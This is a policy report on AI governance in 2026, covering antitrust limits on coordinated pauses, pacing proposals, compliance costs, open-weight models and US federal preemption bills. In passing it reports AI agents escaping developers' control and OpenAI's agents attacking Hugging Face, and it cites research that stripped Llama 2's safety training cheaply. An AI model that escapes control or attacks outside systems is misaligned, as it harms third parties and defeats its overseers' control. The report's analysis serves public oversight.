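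Courts might not accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Companies still have to plan for losing, and successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, the companies could owe $600 million.

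The risk depends on how companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test can still halt a rival's work |
| Companies sign a pause agreement with each other | High, and possibly illegal per se |
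| A statute orders companies to stop at a certain capability | Very low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

To trust a pause, each company needs firm commitments from the others, a way to check them and some penalty for cheating. In an antitrust case, those same features would prove that an agreement existed. Companies therefore have an incentive to keep any understanding vague, which would make it easier to defend but much less effective for safety.

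### Anthropic's request for a waiver

Amodei acknowledged this problem in his September essay, writing that the government would not have to take part in companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Days after the essay, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach such an exemption to the annual defence bill.

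The Trump administration was hostile to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate, though he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of large technology companies, who rarely agree with the administration, did so on this issue. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

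Antitrust specialists were less worried about safety cooperation but no more supportive of an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of experts from across the political spectrum about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that existing law is adequate but guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested *business review letters*, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

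Guidance would help with modest forms of cooperation, such as sharing test methods or warning each other about an agent that escaped. These don't restrict what anyone sells. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over the waiver suggests. But a review letter states only what the Justice Department plans to do, and it would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Companies that want to limit the pace of development together need Congress to change the law or, better, to set the limits itself.

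In Europe, the idea met a more basic objection, that competition itself reduces the risks of AI. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* attributes this view to the EU's top competition official. It is plausible for ordinary defects, since customers can leave a company whose chatbot leaks their data. It is less convincing for loss of control, where the victims may not be customers and companies gain by releasing first.

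### The November pacing proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned from agreements between companies to legislation. It proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and broader powers to control the pace of frontier AI development. Under these proposals, the government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

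The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use it to improve future models. The company could still test the model and possibly sell it, but researchers would have time to find flaws before later models inherited them. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version voluntarily.

Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the time would go mainly to alignment and to protecting the model's weights. He calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

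The six-week delay probably has very little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it postpones them by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The main reason seems to be that engineers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and then train a better model in January than they could have trained in November. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

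The same group expects waiting periods to do more:

| Waiting period | Median delay before AI fully automates AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer period, the forecasters generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. The figures also depend on a model of how much AI speeds up research, which nobody can yet test against the events it predicts. The comparison between the measures is more reliable than any single figure, and it suggests that limiting how companies use a model matters more than limiting when they train it.

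On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which Anthropic considers a poor measure for this purpose. The proposal also raises the antitrust problem if the companies make the agreement themselves. Amodei's proposal avoids most of that problem because the rules would be set by statute, though this requires Congress to pass one.

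Neither plan satisfies those who want a long slowdown. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international deal. If that lead is nine months, a domestic rule that delays American companies by four months would use up nearly half of it unless Chinese developers slowed down too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

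### Who gains from a slowdown

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up. The Next Web reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and put its largest planned run on hold. According to Fortune, it paused training again in September after another escape. Such pauses, if anything, make the industry less concentrated, and they are hard to sustain. A Google DeepMind employee remarked that only the leaders are in a position to slow down, and doubted that Musk's company ever would.

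An agreed slowdown could entrench the leading company. If every company stops at the same time, the leader keeps its lead and its customers have less reason to switch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower race. Karpf's argument does not depend on Amodei being insincere, since a sincere executive can still propose rules that happen to suit the company.

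A rule that slows development can be designed to limit this advantage. A ceiling on capability holds back the companies closest to it and lets others catch up. A waiting period that applies only to models well beyond the previous best would also mainly slow the leader. A limited number of training licences would be much worse for competition, particularly if the first ones went to companies that already had large models. Anyone assessing a proposal to slow development should therefore ask what the company in fifth place could do while the rule was in force.

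### Fixed costs and concentration

Even a rule that treats every company identically can favour large ones, because much of the cost of complying does not grow with sales. A company needs roughly the same lawyers, security reviews and documentation for a model whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Suppose these cost $5 million a year:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
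| $100 million | 5% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% |

The smallest company pays 100 times as much, relative to its revenue, as the largest. With a profit margin of 4% before this cost, the smallest company would lose money.

Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), which adds up the squares of companies' market shares in percent:

*HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

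Four companies with 25% of the market each give an index of 2,500 (4 × 25²). If one leaves and the others divide its customers equally, the index rises to about 3,333 (3 × 33.3²). A monopoly scores 10,000. US merger guidelines adopted in 2023 treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so the four-company and three-company markets both qualify.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index may not reflect the harm a slowdown does to competition. If four equal companies agree to release models half as often, the index stays at 2,500 even though competition has weakened. It is also usually calculated from sales, so a free model that millions of people run on their own computers may barely affect it. For frontier models, compliance is a small part of what keeps newcomers out. If a start-up needs $500 million of computing for one training run, a $5 million safety programme will not be the main deterrent.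 Compliance is a greater burden for small companies that build ordinary products and have to follow the same law as Google.

### What the GDPR did to smaller firms

The best evidence comes from the GDPR, which covers companies of nearly every size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside technology vendors they used for advertising, analytics and similar services. One week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites' use of these vendors had fallen by 15% for users in the EU. Small vendors lost the most, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors.

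This fits the fixed-cost argument, but websites may also have trusted the largest vendors to keep them within the law. By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, though an effect remained in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites may have overreacted at first, or they may have relaxed once they saw how few fines regulators imposed.

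A larger and more worrying effect appeared in mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. The fall in new apps matters more than the loss of abandoned ones, because nobody knows in advance which new apps will become popular. The economists estimated that, in the long run, consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps.

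That estimate comes from a model of the app market, and it leaves out any benefit from better privacy. The law affected almost every app in the store at once, so there was no good comparison group. Google was also removing low-quality apps during those years, which may account for some of the exits.

Later research supports the finding that small firms bore more of the burden. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries by how much they depended on European customers. It found that exposure to the GDPR cut profits by about 8% on average. The fall was nearly twice as large for small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

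Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. The European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%. The researchers estimated that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% increase in the cost of data. People whose information is no longer stored would count some of this as a success. The studies give good reason to simplify compliance for small firms, but less reason to reduce their customers' privacy.

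### Size thresholds and the suspicion of moat-building

Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which a $5 million compliance programme would cost at most 1% of revenue. The EU's safety duties also apply to very few companies. The GDPR's effects on app developers are therefore a poor guide to the effects of frontier safety laws.

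Some still suspect that regulation favors established firms. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could create a "moat" around such firms, though he thought the new protections might also be necessary. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had made a similar argument against regulation a year earlier, when it told Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot".

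Amodei has faced the same accusation for longer. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that his fears conveniently hurt his competitors. He replied in August that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", as quoted by Fortune (2026). It is better to judge a proposal by its text than by anyone's motives. OpenAI's request would have had little effect on start-ups if the $500 million threshold stayed in place. Anthropic's recommendation to lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations deserves more suspicion, unless a revenue threshold accompanies it.

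Thresholds also give companies a reason to stop growing, as the one in Sanders's wealth fund bill does. French companies faced extra duties once they had 50 employees, and economists found an unusually large number with 49. An AI company just below SB 53's threshold might instead sell itself to a larger rival that already complies.

A small developer's model can also be as dangerous as a large developer's. Although revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a developer can pay for a safety programme, it is a poor guide to whether it can build something dangerous, because a well-funded laboratory could train a frontier model before it sold anything. Lawmakers could base safety duties on what a model can do, and use public money or shared testing facilities to help small developers meet them. This would cost taxpayers something, but lawmakers would not have to give up competition in the industry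 to keep AI under control, or the reverse.

### Open-weight models

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Publishing weights is the most direct remedy for concentration, because a hospital, a start-up or a university in Nairobi can then build on the model without paying its developer or asking for permission. If the developer raises its prices or closes down, the copies keep working. Open weights also protect privacy, because people who run a model on their own computers do not have to send their conversations to a company.

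The same independence removes nearly every safeguard that regulators rely on. A developer can ban a user of its chatbot, watch for misuse or withdraw a faulty version, but it can't do any of this once people run the model on their own computers. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection, because users can remove that training. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics processor and less than $200. In one of their tests, the modified model refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

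OpenAI's Chris Lehane described open models, many of them Chinese, as only months behind the best closed ones, according to The Next Web. Amodei says American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. Anything the best closed models can do in December 2026 may therefore be available without controls sometime in 2027.

The best reason to restrict the most capable open models is that publishing weights is irreversible, unlike most regulatory mistakes. If a published model turns out to give real help with a biological weapon, or can spread between servers and resist removal, a government cannot order a recall that would reach every copy. A developer that is wrong about a closed model has at least some chance to correct the mistake. A cautious regulator would therefore want strong evidence of safety before letting a developer publish the weights.

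The best argument against restricting open models is that it may sacrifice their benefits without preventing the harm. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers, whose models users could download instead. It would leave American hospitals and researchers dependent on a few domestic companies or on foreign models they trust less. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that regulators should look at *marginal risk*, the danger open models add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Outside researchers can also study an open model's internal workings, which helps with keeping AI under control. Defenders need capable models too, and small organisations may not be able to afford closed ones.

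The argument from marginal risk is convincing for most models published so far. It gets weaker as models improve, because they could become able to carry out a cyberattack by themselves, which a search engine can't do. The point about China holds up better, but it shows only that a national rule is incomplete. Such a rule could still help, because an American developer's release could be the first to make a particular dangerous ability available to everyone.

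Banning all open models would be excessive, as would exempting them all from regulation. The EU AI Act instead excuses them from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Regulators could go further and require independent testing before a developer publishes the weights of a frontier model. Testers should assume that someone will remove the safety training, since doing so costs little.

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking,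 because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing it.

The delay before open models catch up gives governments some warning. If tests show that a closed model can do something dangerous, officials have perhaps 6 to 12 months to fix vulnerable software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and negotiate with other governments before an open model can do the same. A slowdown that applied only to American closed models would shorten that time, since developers of open models elsewhere would keep working.

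## US federal bills that trade state protections for safety audits

In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft law that would make the largest AI developers submit to safety audits. In exchange, it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it *preemption*. Safety organisations, consumer advocates and unions objected, and in July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. By early December Congress had passed neither.

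### From a moratorium to a trade

Congress first considered preempting state AI laws with almost nothing in return. A clause in a 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Senate removed the clause in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a state willing to fight in court and forgo the money could keep its rules. He therefore also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws,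 with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to back a new attempt. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trahan agreed after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Obernolte accepted new federal duties for AI companies in exchange for Trahan accepting preemption. They produced the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft meant to attract comments before they introduced a bill.

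### What the auditors would examine

The audits would cover the same large developers as the heaviest duties in California's SB 53, using the same compute and revenue thresholds. Each developer would have to hire an *independent verification organisation* licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The first audit would take place within a year of enactment, with another every six months. CAISI could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident.

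The auditor would check whether the company had published a safety framework, followed it and reported incidents. It would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) sets the test for this by requiring precautions adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk.

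Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. It passes if its expected benefits are $10 billion, but it would fail if the chance were really 1 in 100, because the expected loss would then be $20 billion. Nobody can measure such a probability well, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions. The test also doesn't account for who gains and who loses, so a model could pass because it was very profitable for its developer and customers, even if most of the risk fell on people who never used it.

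The definition of catastrophic risk, which closely follows the one in SB 53, limits the audits further. An auditor would not have to check whether a hiring model rejects too many women or a chatbot reveals people's illnesses.

Bullock points out that CAISI might also be unable to make a developer act on an auditor's finding that its precautions are inadequate, though it could penalise the developer for failing to hire an auditor or share its records. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. An auditor paid by the company it examines would therefore risk little by being lenient except losing its licence.

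The draft is clearly better than California's law on incident reporting because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July would very probably have met that definition if at least one of the models was above the compute threshold. The draft is weaker on deadlines, copying California's 15 days when New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours.

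### Whether three kinds of state law would survive

The draft would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covers what a developer does before releasing a model, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether it is safe to release. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply laws that are not specific to AI.

No existing federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to decide what it covers. Bullock expects them to consider what a law does as well as how it is worded. *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) concerned a federal law that barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban as it applied to slaughterhouses. The Court reasoned that otherwise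 a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by framing it as a ban on sales. By the same logic, courts could strike down a state rule on selling chatbots if companies could comply only by retraining the model.

The draft would override California's AI safety law, SB 53, and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, calls this "federalizing" the laws, because similar duties would continue under federal law and state attorneys general could help enforce them. But some whistleblowers would lose protection, because SB 53 covers certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger even if nobody has broken the law, while the draft covers only those who report a violation of federal law. The draft does protect contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

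Californians' right to see or delete their personal data would survive because it is a general law that applies to many kinds of businesses, but rules aimed at training would not. The sponsors say the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Bullock thinks some of the state's privacy regulations on automated decisions would be preempted too. Those regulations govern development, since they require a business to assess the risks before it uses personal data to train certain decision-making systems.

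Ordinary discrimination law would still apply to hiring software under the draft, so Derek Mobley could still sue Workday. New York City's bias audits and California's limits on automated firing would probably survive too, because they regulate employers that use the software. A state law requiring vendors to test a hiring model for bias before selling it would probably be preempted, because evaluating a model before release counts as development. It is less clear what would happen to Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act. The sponsors say they would preserve civil rights and workplace laws, but Bullock lists the Colorado law among those the draft would almost certainly preempt. A court might keep the law's duties on employers and strike out those on developers.

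### One national standard

Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". If a model built in San Francisco can attack a hospital in Ohio, it makes little sense for Ohio's protection to depend on California's legislature. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also favours a national standard, built on the approach that California, New York and Illinois already share.

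The cost of complying with different state laws is a weaker argument for federal preemption in AI than in most industries. The three state safety laws use nearly the same definitions, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours would meet all three deadlines. The burden could grow quickly if 20 more states passed their own laws.

Federal expertise is a much better argument. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted" standards, but no such standards exist for frontier AI, and Bullock doubts that the state could write them. He expects auditors there to compete for clients by being lenient. The draft would let CAISI set rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and on what an audit must cover. It would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently receives $15 million. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the quality of safety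 frameworks, which California can't do. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 even though its published framework describes its precautions in little detail.

Without a statute, the federal government may still intervene, but with fewer safeguards. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock argues that, whether or not the decision was right, officials improvised it with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Congress could pass a law setting out when the government may act and how a company can appeal.

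These advantages depend on who runs the programme. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Supporters can reply that the next administration would inherit the legal powers even if this one neglected them.

### What opponents feared losing

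Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft turns the minimum protection states now provide into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes both men. Both represent safety groups, so concerns about preemption came from people who worry about catastrophe as well as from those who worry about everyday harms.

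The largest loss would be laws that states have not written yet. Legislators regarded SB 53 as a first step, and in November experts advising California's governor recommended independent testing during development and a power to order shutdowns. The draft would block most such measures for three years, a long time when models change every few months. Preemption would then expire, but Bullock fears that Congress would not revisit the 2026 rules.

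Bullock says the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also preempt state laws on chatbots for children, such as Idaho's, if companies can comply only by changing how they train their models. The draft contains no child safety rules to replace them.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates are among the draft bill's opponents. When AI is a substantial factor in a mass layoff, the draft would require the employer to say so in its 60-day notice and estimate the share of job losses that AI caused. The government would also publish employment forecasts and study a programme to help displaced workers. These measures would not themselves save jobs or provide displaced workers with an income, so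 unions have good reason to prefer state legislatures, which might go further.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also doubts the audits that the bills offer. It argues that no market of independent private auditors exists yet, so the government should do the checking until one develops. If it is right, states would give up their laws immediately in return for audits that might be poor for years.

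### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill's preemption clause is much narrower. It would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits of that risk, or incident reporting, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The sponsors aimed the clause at SB 53 and the similar New York and Illinois laws.

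AB 2013, Colorado's law and California's privacy regulations would therefore probably survive. SB 53's whistleblower protections might too, since they are not on the list. California could not require the independent testing its experts recommended, but it might still be able to create a shutdown power. But the summary gives no expiry date for the preemption, so the new clause may last far longer than the three years in the draft.

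The FRONTIER Act also changes who faces which checks:

| Developer | Threshold, besides training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework and have its compliance audited every year |
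| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also let a licensed organisation continuously assess whether its precautions are adequate |

The bill measures revenue and spending over the previous three years. Officials could raise all of these thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend the bill to a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

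An auditor that believed a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making new findings, and the company could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which would make improvised action like the Fable order harder. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the bill cuts the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

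Some critics of the June draft came to support the new bill, the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI auditing, had been concerned about the draft but called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, crediting its narrower preemption and its audits. However, the FRONTIER Act leaves out the draft's measures for workers.

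### The Senate draft and the November proposals

In September senators were negotiating a bill that went further in both its safety requirements and its limits on state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based partly on two Senate aides. Developers of the most advanced models would have a *duty of care*, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but its text had not been published, so it was unclear which ones.

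The negotiators were Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts, but who should run the tests was still in dispute. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. If the final text covered only those threats, states could lose their rules on loss of control with no federal rule to replace them.

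House proposals from November 2026 would instead leave stronger state laws in force, making federal law a minimum, as it is for wages. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, a state could still require them within 24, but developers could no longer take the 15 days California allows. This answers Carson's objection almost completely. The proposals give companies much less, because the strictest large state could still set the rules for the whole country, and Republicans who want uniformity have little reason to vote for them.

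| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Suspends laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft of June 4, which led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Blocks state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Introduced July 23, but had not reached the House floor by mid-September |
| Senate draft | Overrides state AI laws, to an unknown extent | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
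| November House proposals | Leave stronger state laws standing | Proposals only |

Congress has moved slowly on AI in general. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of them had reached the House floor. The November 3 elections gave Democrats a reason to wait. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that a House Democratic panel was preparing AI policies in case the party won a majority. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

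### Whether catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

Critics, including the journal *Nature* in a 2023 editorial, have long argued that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. The June draft looks like an example of this distraction, since it offered audits for catastrophic risk in exchange for giving up some state laws, including those on training data and perhaps hiring.

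The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

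This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. But the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. Erich Grunewald's earlier essay, *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), used measures other than surveys, such as policy, search interest and funding. It also found little sign of distraction, but such trends can't show what would have happened if nobody had discussed catastrophe.

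Neither finding settles what happens when legislators bargain, because a bill can require them to give up one protection to get another, even if voters worry about both issues at once. Suppose a legislator values federal safety audits at 2 points and the state laws she would have to give up at 3. She votes against the trade. Then a frightening new model raises the value she puts on audits to 5, and she votes for the trade. A survey would show that she cares about the state laws as much as before, but those laws would still be lost if the bill passed.

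Something like this seems to have happened to Trahan, if Mythos persuaded her to accept preemption. But concern about catastrophe did not create the demand for preemption. The 2025 moratorium would have overridden far more state law and offered almost no protection in return. Concern about catastrophe gave Democrats a reason to negotiate and gave the public something in exchange for the lost state protections.

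The trade was also partly unnecessary. Within seven weeks, the sponsors dropped most of the threat to privacy and hiring laws, kept the audits and added emergency powers. Safety organisations had pressed for narrower preemption. The June draft therefore looks more like an opening offer than the result of an unavoidable conflict between the two kinds of risk. The EU's code of practice is a better example of crowding out, because one draft moved discrimination to an optional list but kept loss of control mandatory.

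Legislators' time is harder to share than public concern, and work on child safety can take time away from AI legislation. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation that he had scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.
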